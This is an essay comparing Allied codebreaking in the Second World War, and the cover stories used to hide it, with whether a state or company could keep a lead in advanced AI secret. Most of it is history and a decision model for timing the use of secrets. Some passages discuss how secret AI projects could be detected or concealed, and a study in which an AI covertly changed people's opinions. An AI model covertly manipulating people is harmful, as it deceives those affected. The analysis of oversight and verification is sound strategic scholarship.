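# Codebreaking and Advanced AI: How Far a Secret Advantage Can Stay Hidden

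## The comparison between codebreaking and advanced AI

Codebreaking means reading a secret message without having the key, and its successes can stay hidden for a long time. *Enigma*, a blog essay, recounts that by 1942 the Western Allies routinely read German army and air force messages on the day they were sent, and that the public learned of this only in 1974. Some people expect a breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) to give the same sort of advantage, with a government or company getting far ahead, telling nobody, and profiting for years. Others argue that the comparison fails because an AI system has to do something in the world before it is worth much, and outsiders can notice what it does.

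### Ciphers and AI systems

A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can restore it. The key is secret information that determines which of many possible scramblings the sender used. On Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, the key was the day's arrangement of rotors and plugboard wiring. The popular science site ZME Science puts the number of possible configurations at over 150 quintillion. An outsider starts with interception, which means getting a copy of the scrambled message, for instance by recording a radio signal. The outsider could then try every key. For a key of n binary digits, this takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra digit doubles the work, and a 128-digit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Codebreakers look for quicker methods through cryptanalysis, the study of how to defeat ciphers without the key. Schneier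 on Security's *The NSA's Cryptographic Capabilities* (2013) describes all cryptanalytic attacks as shortcuts to that exhaustive search. A decrypt is a message that codebreakers have made readable again. Passive decryption means intercepting and reading messages without sending anything to the target or changing anything in its systems.

For most of history, sender and receiver had to share the same secret key. Public-key encryption, available to the public since 1977, lets two strangers agree on a secret over an open line, and web browsing and messaging apps now depend on it. It relies on operations that are easy to do and seem hard to undo, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) points out that nobody has proved they are hard to undo. An eavesdropper can also store encrypted traffic now, so a break found in ten years could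 expose messages sent today.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Each system is built around a model, a very large network of simple calculations with adjustable numbers. In training, the developer shows the model examples, or lets it attempt tasks and scores the results, and a program adjusts the numbers to improve the output. Running the model means giving the trained network a task and letting it compute an answer. Both require compute, meaning chips and processing time. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, estimates that the compute behind the largest models is more than ten billion times that of the largest in 2010, and reports that performance improved steadily over that period.

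Developers can also improve AI systems through algorithmic advances, which are better methods for building or running AI, rather than through more chips or data. One such advance, announced in autumn 2024, lets models use more compute to reason before they answer. A model may therefore fail a task when given little compute but succeed when given more, so a brief test can understate what it can do.

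### Why the comparison attracts people

A way to break a cipher and a better way to train an AI model both begin as ideas, which a few people could keep secret for a while. In the 1970s the US National Security Agency knew of a technique, differential cryptanalysis, that broke a variety of ciphers outsiders thought secure. Academic researchers did not learn that these ciphers were insecure until the early 1990s, according to Schneier on Security. An AI developer could also keep a newly trained system hidden for a while through internal use, meaning that only the developer or a few approved users can use it and it is not released publicly. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) described systems considerably ahead of public ones as increasingly confined to company labs, and gave the example of an OpenAI model with gold-medal-level mathematics that was still months from release.

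Neither codebreaking nor advanced AI requires a test explosion that rivals could detect. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman recalls that Washington learned of the Soviet Union's covert nuclear test from paper filters on British and American weather aircraft, which picked up radioactive samples in the following days and weeks. Some senior American officials still doubted that the test had happened. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field, and thinks people may take some time to recognise that it has arrived.

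Several writers say that states would hide an advantage gained through AI. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that a lack of public disclosure should not reassure anyone, because other countries would try to keep secret any breakthrough that gave them a strategic advantage. They mean discoveries made with AI, in fields such as codebreaking or submarine detection, rather than new methods for building AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would also hide AI development itself. If the first state to reach superintelligence will dominate the other, both have strong incentives for extreme secrecy, and one might even publish false information to look less advanced than it is. Companies could also have reasons for secrecy. *Speculating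 on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that a firm using its best systems mainly to speed up its own research would care less about selling them to millions of people. It calls a secret intelligence explosion of that kind "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

Others doubt that the secret would hold. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call keeping a superintelligence project secret "likely impossible given the scale required". AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that China's leadership would find out about an American project even if the American public did not. It cites the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A government might still attempt secrecy even if it is unlikely to succeed.

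The comparison tends to blur different motives for secrecy, though. The Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* defines "clandestine capabilities" as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. A broken cipher fits that definition almost perfectly, since a target that learns of the break can change the cipher. An AI system keeps working after a rival learns of it, but its owner has to fear that the rival will copy the method, speed up its own work, or attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrence regime in which states respond to any rival's bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to hide how advanced its AI is.

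The owner of an AI lead may also have reason to reveal it. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes a trade-off between signalling a secret capability for political gain and concealing it to protect its value in war. It finds that states are more willing to signal a capability when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. On that reasoning, the owner of a durable AI lead has more cause to reveal part of it than a codebreaker has to reveal a broken cipher.

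### Three claims against the comparison

The case against the comparison has no canonical text. Writers on AI strategy supply parts of it, usually while arguing about something else. It comes down to three claims:

1. Decryption is passive, while an AI system yields its benefit only once its owner deploys it.
2. Deployment leaves traces.
3. A broken cipher concerns one target, while AI is general.

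If claims 1 and 2 both hold, the owner of a secret AI lead must either leave it unused or risk revealing it. Under claim 3, a general advantage would be worth far more than the ability to read one enemy's messages, and its owner would be tempted to use it in many more ways.

Claim 1 treats AI as an active capability, meaning one that benefits its owner only through actions that others could in principle notice. This view has decent support where the benefit is economic or military strength. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the institution assimilates it. Katzke and Futerman note that a state might gain from human-level general AI by spreading it through its economy rather than by being first to develop it. A country would probably find it hard to spread AI through its economy in secret.

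Claim 1 does not hold in general, however, because some decrypts are worthless without action and some of an AI system's answers are valuable without it. A decrypt that gives a convoy's position achieves nothing until an admiral moves ships, and the enemy may see the ships move. An AI system can produce things that work much as decrypts do, such as an estimate of a rival's intentions or a mathematical method. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI will make significant scientific discoveries inside a datacenter "with minimal observability". They add that advances made within a small datacenter may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside. Claim 1 is therefore strong where the payoff is growth or weapons in the field, but weak where it is knowledge.

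In claim 2, a "trace" is anything an outsider could observe that is more likely if the hidden advantage exists than if it does not. The closer those two probabilities are, the weaker the evidence. A run of successful computer intrusions is more likely if the attacker has a powerful secret AI, but a talented team or a helpful insider would also produce one. Claim 2 therefore requires both visible effects and someone who is collecting the observations and can tell AI apart from the ordinary explanations before the advantage has served its purpose.

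Generous and colleagues describe what they call a controversial study, in which a Swiss group covertly used AI to argue with people and changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time. The public objected to the secrecy of the research. Generous and colleagues observe that almost nobody discussed the obvious implication that well-resourced groups could have been doing the same for worse purposes without anyone knowing. This does not prove that anyone did so, but the study shows that an AI system can act on the world without its targets recognising it.

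Claim 3 holds only if broken ciphers are narrow, AI is broad, and breadth makes hiding harder. Enigma is a good example of narrowness, since a day's settings opened only the messages that used them. Public-key encryption is a poor one, since a fast way to factor large numbers would threaten everyone who relies on that problem being hard. There is better evidence that AI is broad. Pruet and colleagues report that marked improvements in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks have tended to arrive together, so the group that crosses one threshold first may be the first to cross many. They also allow for "spiky AI", with extraordinary abilities in a few areas such as cybersecurity. Codebreaking and AI also overlap, since by 2026 an AI model had found new attacks on two cryptographic algorithms.

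The weakest part of claim 3 is the idea that a broader capability is more likely to expose its owner. A general AI system gives its owner more ways to be noticed, but the owner can avoid the conspicuous uses and keep the inconspicuous ones, whereas someone who has broken one cipher can only choose whether to read the messages. Breadth exposes the owner only if the conspicuous uses are too valuable to forgo, or if the owner cannot control everyone who has access.

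### Four kinds of secret, and strategic warning

Whether an AI advance could "stay secret" depends on what the owner is trying to hide. Four things are worth separating.

| What the owner hides | In codebreaking | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | That an office is attacking a rival's ciphers | That a project is building a frontier system |
| Capability | Which ciphers the office can read, and how quickly | What the system can do, and how reliably |
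| Method | The shortcut behind the success | The algorithmic advance or training recipe |
| Use | Whose messages it reads, and who acts on them | Which tasks the owner gives the system |

An owner can lose one of these secrets and keep the rest. Katzke and Futerman's point about scale mainly concerns whether a project's existence can stay secret. So do most of the search methods in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which include human sources, signals intelligence, and financial records that might show chip rentals or hiring. Someone who finds a project may still know little about how capable its system is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the capability of secret, internally used systems as harder to monitor than that of systems in outside use, and lists spies, leaks, whistleblowers, interviews and hacking as ways to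 learn about it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes the size of the risk from secret projects, and what governments could do to detect them, among its open research questions.

The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that outsiders can know about an AI developer and still miss how much it can do with the chips it has. Its R1 model of January 2025 cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models, which its developers attributed partly to algorithmic advances. According to the AI Frontiers commentary on deterrence, senior policymakers from two US administrations said they were surprised.

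Strategic warning is reliable notice of a rival's major new capability, early enough for a government to complete its response by the time the rival can use it. In defence, responding can take a very long time. Generous and colleagues say that even modest modifications to nuclear warheads typically take a decade, and the AI Frontiers article on encryption cites an official US estimate of 10 to 20 years to bring new encryption algorithms into use.

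This is why warning depends mostly on capability. A government that knows only that a project exists cannot tell whether it has two years or twenty. Evidence of use tends to come when the rival already has the system, which may leave L at zero. The method matters a great deal to anyone who wants to copy it, but a government can often prepare without knowing it. Generous and colleagues similarly argue that giving meaningful warning of a class of threats is often easier than working out in detail how to create one.

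Learning a rival's method does matter when it gives early warning of a capability. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that China will probably have time to notice and respond if American progress unfolds over months to years. A large algorithmic breakthrough could catch China off guard, though IAPS would find such a jump surprising because progress has been fairly steady so far. A rival counting chips would see nothing unusual after such a breakthrough, and news of the new method might be its only warning.

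Overestimating or underestimating a rival's capability can be dangerous. The AI Frontiers commentary on deterrence describes a hypothetical case in which American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is surging ahead, and order sabotage, when the chips were for a nationwide cloud computing service. In another, American spy agencies miss a powerful new model design until it is too late to respond. Pruet and colleagues write that a state is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond, so even a rough estimate of a rival's capability can help keep the peace if it is sound enough to support that belief.

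## Reading enemy messages in secret and acting on them

Claim 1 contrasts passive decryption with AI that has to act. The best-documented test of the codebreaking half is Ultra, the intelligence that the Allies drew from the more important enemy ciphers of the Second World War. Most of it came from the German Enigma machine, and some from an Italian machine cipher and from the German teleprinter ciphers that the codebreakers called Fish. The main centre was Bletchley Park, a country estate north-west of London. Harry Hinsley, who worked there during the war and later became the official historian of British intelligence, put its staff at about 120 in 1939 and about 7,000 at the beginning of 1944 (*The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, 1993).

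The breaking of Enigma stayed secret for almost three decades after the war. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, described it in a 1973 book, but Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret*, recalls that few people in Britain or America paid attention to a book in French. The wider public learned of Ultra in 1974 from *The Ultra Secret*, by F. W. Winterbotham, a former Royal Air Force officer. Britain began to release the decrypts in 1977, so historians can now compare what commanders knew with what they did.

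### From a radio message to two sunken ships

In November 1941 the British attacked the German and Italian army in Libya, which depended on supplies shipped across the Mediterranean. Two German merchant ships, the *Maritza* and the *Procida*, were to carry aviation fuel and bombs from Greece to the Libyan port of Benghazi. German aircraft in North Africa had only 730 tons of that fuel left and burned 120 to 150 tonnes a day, according to *Reports by HMS Aurora on actions of Force K, 1941* (2009), an account of the naval records on the history blog Rommel's Riposte. The two ships were bringing 2,300 tons.

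The British followed the voyage through Ultra. An Enigma message passed through eight steps between the German transmitter and a British attack.

| Step | What the British did | What the sender could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | Operators at listening stations wrote down the radio signal | Nothing |
| Recovery of the daily key | Codebreakers searched for that day's machine settings | Nothing |
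| Decryption | Staff used the settings to turn the signal back into German | Nothing |
| Translation | Linguists repaired garbled words and wrote an English version | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | Staff summarised or reworded the text | Nothing |
| Delivery | A special unit sent it to a commander in a separate cipher | A British radio signal, unreadable unless that cipher was broken too |
| Decision | The commander chose whether and how to respond | Nothing at first, then perhaps unusual orders or movements |
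| Action | Aircraft and warships went to the target | The aircraft, the warships and the losses |

The hard part of reading Enigma messages was finding the keys. The Germans changed the settings at midnight, and at one time they ran about fifty Enigma networks, each with its own key. Bletchley Park attacked them with the Bombe, an electromechanical machine that searched for settings consistent with a guess at part of a message. By Hinsley's account, the codebreakers usually found the highest-priority keys by breakfast and could then read the rest of that day's signals on those networks as they arrived. The work was much slower early in the war. Deutsch mentions a message intercepted on 26 October 1939 whose setting the codebreakers did not find until 17 January 1940.

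Delivering decrypts was risky because it was the first step that required sending anything by radio. Hinsley notes that the Germans read a British naval convoy cipher for a long period up to the end of 1942. If a British officer had repeated a decrypt in that cipher, the Germans could have recognised their own message. The British therefore sent Ultra in special ciphers, and the units that handled it at each headquarters gave it only to named officers. The British were also wary of telling the Soviet Union too much, partly because Enigma decrypts showed that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers. They sent Moscow summaries and attributed them to senior German officers who were leaking news through Switzerland.

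On 23 November 1941 Winston Churchill telegraphed Admiral Andrew Cunningham, the British naval commander in the Mediterranean, to ask what he proposed to do about ships bound for Benghazi. Churchill wrote that "the stopping of these ships may save thousands of lives" (Gilbert, 2011, *Churchill and Intelligence*). The admiral at Malta then told Force K, a squadron of two cruisers and two destroyers, where to find the convoy. He told them by word of mouth so that there was no signal to intercept or paper to capture.

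The Germans had nothing to notice until 24 November, when their aircraft shadowed Force K for most of its approach. Radio operators on the destroyer *Lively* imitated an enemy station and, using the correct procedure, ordered the other stations to keep silent, which they did for half an hour. At 15:24 the crew of the cruiser *Penelope* sighted smoke. They opened fire on the escorts at 15:45, and by 16:31 both merchant ships had sunk. Rescuers found no survivors from either.

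### The rules for using Ultra

An enemy who saw warships arrive did not necessarily know why they had come, and the Allies wrote detailed rules to keep the reason secret. The War Department's *Regulations for Maintaining the Security of Special Intelligence* (1944) covered American and British forces in the Pacific and Asia. They warned that one ill-considered action could lead the enemy to change its ciphers, and that the Allies could then lose their knowledge of its operations "on all fronts". A commander who used Ultra carelessly to sink one ship therefore risked everyone else's intelligence as well as his own.

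The regulations forbade risking the source for a "momentary tactical advantage". Commanders could attack a specific land or sea target revealed by Ultra only if they had also arranged reconnaissance or other suitable camouflage. Because the enemy might capture and question pilots, commanders could tell them only what reconnaissance or another ordinary source might have supplied. Orders to lower units could not give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, or name a ship known only from Ultra. The War Department also advised against moving officers who had handled Ultra to posts where they might be captured.

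These rules date from July 1944, but similar disguises go back to the start of the war. *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a post-war review for the United States Communications Intelligence Board (USCIB), describes how Britain at first passed off its best decrypts as reports from secret agents. (COMINT is intelligence from intercepted communications.) The invented spy, Boniface, supposedly ran a network of informants inside Germany. Gilbert describes a May 1941 message to General Archibald Wavell that carried a two-letter prefix of the kind used for individual spies, so that anyone else who saw it would assume an agent had sent it.

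Britain disguised its decrypts as reports from an imaginary spy called Boniface, and some commanders lost good intelligence because they doubted him. The USCIB review divides the early readers into those who knew the source and used the reports properly, those who guessed it and sometimes misused them, and those who threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels". Britain dropped the disguise by the end of 1943 for political reasons, not because it had failed. Churchill used the name even with generals who knew the truth. On 4 November 1942, during the battle of El Alamein, he telegraphed one of them, "Presume you have read all the Boniface."

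Secrecy could also do more harm than good. Before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American officials restricted their decrypts of Japanese diplomatic messages so tightly that many policymakers never saw them. The congressional committee that investigated the attack, which the USCIB review quotes at length, concluded that officials had valued keeping the codebreaking secret more than the information it produced. The committee thought careful paraphrasing could have protected the source while letting more people see the information.

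### Convoys that had to see an aircraft first

In the Mediterranean, the British usually disguised their codebreaking as reconnaissance. Hinsley says that before they attacked any of these ships, an aircraft or submarine had to sight it and send a report that the Germans and Italians would intercept. The British put the aircraft or submarine on the right route without telling its crew why. As a result, Hinsley says, the Axis believed Britain had 400 submarines when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta when it had three aeroplanes there. He gave those figures in a talk about fifty years later, and they may be exaggerated. But an enemy that overestimated British forces in this way could explain its losses without suspecting that its codes had been broken.

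The destruction of the Italian Beta convoy, also called the Duisburg convoy after its largest ship, shows the procedure. According to Defense Media Network, Cunningham learned from Ultra in early November 1941 that seven supply ships were due to leave Naples for Tripoli on the 7th. He passed the information to Malta, and on the afternoon of the 8th a Maryland reconnaissance plane spotted the convoy. Force K attacked shortly before one in the morning on 9 November. It sank all seven merchant ships, totaling about 39,800 tons, and the destroyer *Fulmine*, and suffered only splinter damage to one destroyer. A British submarine torpedoed a second Italian destroyer, the *Libeccio*, while it was picking up survivors. The cargo included 389 vehicles and some 17,000 tons of fuel.

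The British publicized the attack, and Wairarapa Times-Age's *Against Odds* (1941) reported it in New Zealand on 10 November, along with Churchill's congratulations. Only the intelligence behind it had to stay hidden, and Churchill worried about that. He asked Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, about a naval signal from Malta that gave details of a convoy. Menzies replied that the signal came from an aircraft sighting, which had "quite naturally" matched what the British already knew. Because the officers at Malta could truthfully report the sighting, their story was much harder to disprove than a lie would have been.

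Ultra's role in this battle is disputed. Regia Marina's *The Duisburg (Beta) Convoy Battle* says the British learned of the convoy from German air force messages, but a note on the same page says Santoni denies this. The evidence for Ultra's role is stronger in the case of the *Maritza* and *Procida*, because Churchill's telegram, which drew on a decrypt, dates from the day before the sinking. There too, an aircraft was in contact with the convoy that afternoon, and British reports at the time credited an aerial sighting.

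Over a longer period the losses were severe. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Four Victories*, the Italians sent 43 ships to Africa between 18 November and 13 December 1941, of which only 14 arrived, 16 sank and the rest turned back. Hinsley's earlier lecture, also titled *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), says that attacks guided by Ultra destroyed 33% of the cargo and 41% of the fuel shipped in the second half of August 1942, and 45% of the cargo in October.

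An aircraft can explain a single sinking, but not why the British keep finding the most important ships. Churchill saw this danger, and during the Libyan battle he told General Claude Auchinleck, the British commander there, to let Ultra into the battle zone only as statements on his own authority, with no trace of origin "and not too close a coincidence".

In the Atlantic the British first used Ultra to steer convoys away from German submarines (U-boats). When a convoy avoided attack this way, the Germans had no single event to explain. In the four months to the end of June 1941, U-boats sank about 282,000 tons of shipping a month. From July to December the average fell to 120,000 tons, although more U-boats were at sea. Hinsley, who credits the decrypts with saving about 350 ships, points out that this still left a pattern, because U-boats sighted fewer convoys even as the number of U-boats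 rose.

Britain could not use reconnaissance flights to explain why convoys failed to appear, so it spread a rumour that its radar could find a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. Captured pilots repeated the story under interrogation, and German prisoners passed it on in letters home. American officers told their own forces that estimates of submarine positions came from direction finding, which locates a ship by taking bearings on its radio signals. Both methods were real, so exaggerating their range was easier than inventing something new.

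Unlike most keepers of secrets, codebreakers could read what the enemy said about the leak. In early March 1943 the British general Bernard Montgomery, forewarned by decrypts, moved 400 tanks to meet a German attack at Medenine in Tunisia. The attackers left 52 tanks on the field, and the British lost none. Three days later, Gilbert writes, further decrypts showed that the Germans had grown suspicious of how much the British knew. The British could see this suspicion in time to be more careful, at least as long as the Germans discussed it in a cipher the British could read.

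### Yamamoto and Coventry

Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto commanded the Japanese Combined Fleet and had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. In April 1943 American codebreakers read a message with the timetable for his tour of bases in the Solomon Islands. On 18 April sixteen American fighters flew more than 400 miles from Guadalcanal, low over the sea, and met his aircraft over Bougainville almost exactly on schedule. They shot down both bombers in his party, killing Yamamoto.

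The interception of Yamamoto's plane was hard to pass off as chance. Convoys crossed the Mediterranean regularly, so the British could let one pass if no aircraft was available to sight it, but the Americans had no reason to expect a second chance at Yamamoto. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, asked his intelligence officer whether Japan had an equally able replacement and approved the operation after hearing that it did not.

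The Americans spread a story that coastwatchers, Allied observers hidden on the islands, had seen Yamamoto board his plane at Rabaul. But the fighters had to leave Guadalcanal before he took off, so anyone who compared the departure times could have seen that a sighting at Rabaul did not explain the interception. The story still served its purpose, since Japan, like Germany, kept trusting its ciphers despite repeated reasons to suspect them.

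Coventry is the usual example of choosing not to act on enemy messages in order to keep the codebreaking secret. German bombers devastated the city on the night of 14 November 1940 and killed more than 500 people. When Ultra became public in 1974, Winterbotham claimed that it had given several hours' warning that Coventry was the target. His claim led to the story that Churchill let the city be bombed rather than reveal that Britain was reading Enigma.

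Historians who have studied the records reject the story. *Did ULTRA win the Second World War?*, a post on the history blog Napoleon vs Wellington, quotes N. E. Evans's 1976 study of the raid, which found that Ultra gave notice of a large air attack and of the radio signals that would precede it, but "made no further contribution". Churchill expected a raid on London that evening and turned back to the city instead of leaving for the country. The Royal Air Force also took countermeasures, including attacks on German bomber bases, which it would hardly have done if the government had decided to let the raid succeed. In his 1992 lecture, Hinsley goes further and finds no substance in claims that Ultra helped against the German bombing of 1940 and 1941.

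Although Coventry is not an example, the Allies may have held back at other times to protect Ultra. The 1944 rules required them to do so whenever they could not disguise an attack.

### Seized codebooks, provoked messages and a false water shortage

Most of the daily work on Ultra was passive, since it sent the Germans nothing and did not interfere with their systems, but some of the methods that made it possible were active.

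Theft was the codebreaking method most exposed to discovery. Hinsley, who helped the navy plan the captures, says Bletchley Park needed captured material before even the Bombe could break any keys except the German air force's. In May 1941 the Royal Navy boarded the German weather ship *München* and, a few days later, the submarine U-110. Deutsch lists the haul as codebooks, wireless logs and schedules of daily machine settings, along with an undamaged Enigma from U-110. By early June the British could read all radio traffic between the German navy and its ships at sea. They could do so for about two months, until the captured settings ran out.

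Boarding a ship is hard to keep secret because its crew are witnesses. The British hurried the U-110 survivors below deck so that they would not see the search, and the submarine sank under tow the next day. To the German navy, it was another U-boat that had failed to return. If a single survivor had sent home word of the boarding, the navy could have replaced the settings at once, ending the advantage the British had gained from the capture.

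Provoking the enemy into sending a message carried less risk. The Bombe needed a crib, a stretch of text that the codebreakers could guess correctly. To get one, they sometimes asked the Royal Air Force to lay mines at a chosen spot, a practice known at Bletchley Park as gardening. German stations would then radio a warning containing the mines' position, which the codebreakers already knew. The Germans could see the mines, and perhaps the aircraft that dropped them, but Britain regularly laid mines to sink ships. To detect the ruse, the Germans would have had to ask why the mines lay in that particular place, and they seldom had reason to ask that about a minefield near a shipping lane.

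The ruse before the battle of Midway went further, because the Americans sent a message for the enemy to read. In May 1942 American codebreakers in Hawaii knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF". They believed this was Midway, a small American base in the Pacific, but officials in Washington were not convinced. The codebreakers sent instructions to Midway by undersea cable, which the Japanese could not intercept. The base then announced by radio, in plain English, that its equipment for making fresh water had broken down. Japanese listeners picked this up, and the Americans soon read a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water.

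The false report could have given away the trap, because a suspicious Japanese officer might have wondered why a base would broadcast such a weakness unencrypted. But careless radio operators were common enough to make a trap the less likely explanation. The Americans also needed only one short message, because they were confirming a place name, not breaking the cipher from scratch. Once they were sure of the target, Nimitz could send his carriers to wait for the Japanese fleet. In the battle that followed in early June, Japan lost four aircraft carriers and the United States lost one.

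### Where the gain came from

Claim 1 is therefore right about reading messages but mostly wrong about benefiting from them. The *Maritza* and *Procida* sank because warships went to intercept them. Atlantic convoys survived because they changed course, and Japan lost its carriers at Midway because American carriers were waiting. In each case, codebreaking affected the war through movements that the enemy could observe, or through a pattern of missing encounters that it could in principle have worked out.

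Some uses of Ultra were much less likely to expose it, because they supported action that the Allies would probably have taken anyway. At the end of April 1943, the British floated a body carrying forged letters ashore in Spain to suggest that the Allies would land in Greece rather than Sicily, their real target. London decrypted a German order to strengthen the Greek coast the day it was sent. The order showed that the deception was working, and the Allies gained by going ahead with their existing plan. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, Ultra helped the Allies locate 58 German divisions in the west with very few important errors and adjust the plan for one of the beaches. The Germans already expected an invasion, and nothing about its arrival suggested that a cipher had been broken.

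The more visible uses of decrypted messages stayed secret because another explanation was always available. When a reconnaissance aircraft had been seen overhead, a sinking looked nearly as likely without Ultra as with it, so it was only weak evidence of codebreaking. Such explanations were plausible because Britain had aircraft, submarines, radar and spies, and the enemy knew it. Yamamoto's death was harder to explain without codebreaking because few ordinary causes could have put sixteen fighters over Bougainville at that minute.

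Codebreakers also had to act on what they learned, and they kept their secret for decades, so the need to act does not by itself separate AI from codebreaking. For the owner of a secret AI system, it matters more whether rivals could mistake the system's results for the work of something they already know about, such as a talented research team or a well-placed spy.

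## When to use a secret that use may expose

Using Ultra risked exposing it, so Allied commanders had to decide which targets were worth that risk. Robert Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, found that many kinds of secret involve the same decision. A cracked code, a double agent (a spy who has secretly changed sides) or a new weapon can surprise an opponent, but it may lose its value once the opponent has seen it in use. Its owner can risk it now or save it for an event that may matter more.

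Axelrod illustrates the choice with a dice game in which the player pays to stay in while waiting for a good roll. On average, a player who accepts any roll wins $7, one who holds out for a three or better wins $8.25, and one who insists on a six loses $3.

Thirty-five years later, Axelrod and Iliev applied this reasoning to computer intrusions in *Timing of cyber conflict*. Many intrusions rely on a zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw that the software's makers do not know about. As with a broken cipher, the target can end the advantage by repairing the flaw.

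### The model

The model runs in steps of a year. Each year the owner faces a situation with certain stakes, s, which measure how much the owner would gain by using the resource just then. The owner knows the current stakes and how likely different stakes are in general, but not when a big occasion will come. The owner therefore sets a threshold, T, and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach it. The other quantities are:

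- **Stealth (S):** the probability that the resource will still be usable next year if the owner uses it now.
- **Persistence (P):** the probability that it will still be usable next year if the owner does not use it now.
- **Discount (w):** how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. At w = 0.9, a dollar next year counts as 90 cents.
- **Average gain, G(T):** the average stakes in the years when the owner uses the resource.
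- **Value (V):** what the resource is worth to its owner, counting all future uses.

An owner who uses the resource gets G(T) now and has a chance S of still holding it next year, which is worth wSV today. An owner who waits gets nothing now and keeps wPV. Weighting the two outcomes by how often they occur gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) · [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] · wPV

Here Pr(s ≥ T) is the probability that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year. V appears on both sides because an owner who still has the resource next year is back in the same position. Solving for V gives:

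V = Pr(s ≥ T) · G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) · w · (P − S)]

The numerator is the average gain per year while the resource lasts. In the denominator, 1 − wP is the share of the resource's value that the owner loses each year even without using it, because the target may repair the flaw and later gains count for less. The remaining term is the extra loss from use, which depends on how often the owner uses the resource and how much each use cuts its chance of survival. If use adds no risk, P equals S and this term is zero.

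According to the formula, using the resource in any single year reduces expected future value by w(P − S)V, so the owner should use it when that year's stakes are higher than that.

### Reading and acting, in numbers

Axelrod and Iliev set the stakes each year by rolling a fair six-sided die. Suppose w and P are both 0.9.

If a codebreaker can benefit from reading messages without adding any risk, S is also 0.9. The denominator is then 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 at every threshold, so the codebreaker has no reason to hold back. The best threshold is 1, the average gain is 3.5, and V = 3.5 / 0.19, or about 18.4.

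Now suppose that acting halves the chance of survival, so that S = 0.45. With a threshold of 3, the owner acts in two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average each time. The top of the fraction is 3, the bottom is 0.19 + 0.27 = 0.46, and V is about 6.5. No other threshold does better. Acting on every roll gives 5.9, and waiting for a six gives 3.9. The single-year rule gives the same answer. Each use reduces future value by about 2.6, so it is worth acting on a three but not on a two.

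In this example, if using a resource does not make exposure more likely, the resource is worth nearly three times as much and lasts ten years on average instead of two and a half.

Ultra lay somewhere between these cases, because the British cover stories raised S. If a cover story raised S from 0.45 to 0.8, the value of the resource would almost double, to 12.6, and the owner could act on any roll except a one. The table applies the formula to these cases and two others.

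| Case | P | S | Possible stakes | Best policy | Value | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use adds no risk | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 6 | Always use | 18.4 | 10 |
| Good cover story | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 to 6 | Use at 2 or more | 12.6 | 5.5 |
| Use halves survival | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1 to 6 | Use at 3 or more | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Resource will soon expire anyway | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 to 6 | Always use | 4.3 | 1.25 |
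| Rare, very high stakes | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | Use at 16 or more | 24.6 | 4 |

The secret lasts longer on average in the last case, because its owner is waiting for a rare, important occasion. The value in that case is not comparable with the others, because the payoffs are larger.

### What makes waiting worthwhile

High persistence and high stealth both make a resource more valuable, but they have opposite effects on when to use it. High persistence lets owners wait because the resource will remain usable if left unused, while high stealth gives them little reason to wait because they can use the resource without losing it.

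Waiting is also better when a few events matter far more than the rest, a pattern Axelrod and Iliev think is typical of international affairs. By contrast, one month is worth about as much as another to criminals with stolen credit card details, so they should use the details as soon and for as long as possible.

China's halt to exports of rare earths, which are used in electronics and cars, shows what can go wrong when the owner of a resource uses it too soon. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97% of world rare-earth exports, abruptly stopped them, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China so that the same threat would not work again. Axelrod and Iliev describe this control over exports as a resource with high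 persistence and low stealth, and think China should have saved it for something more important than the captain's release.

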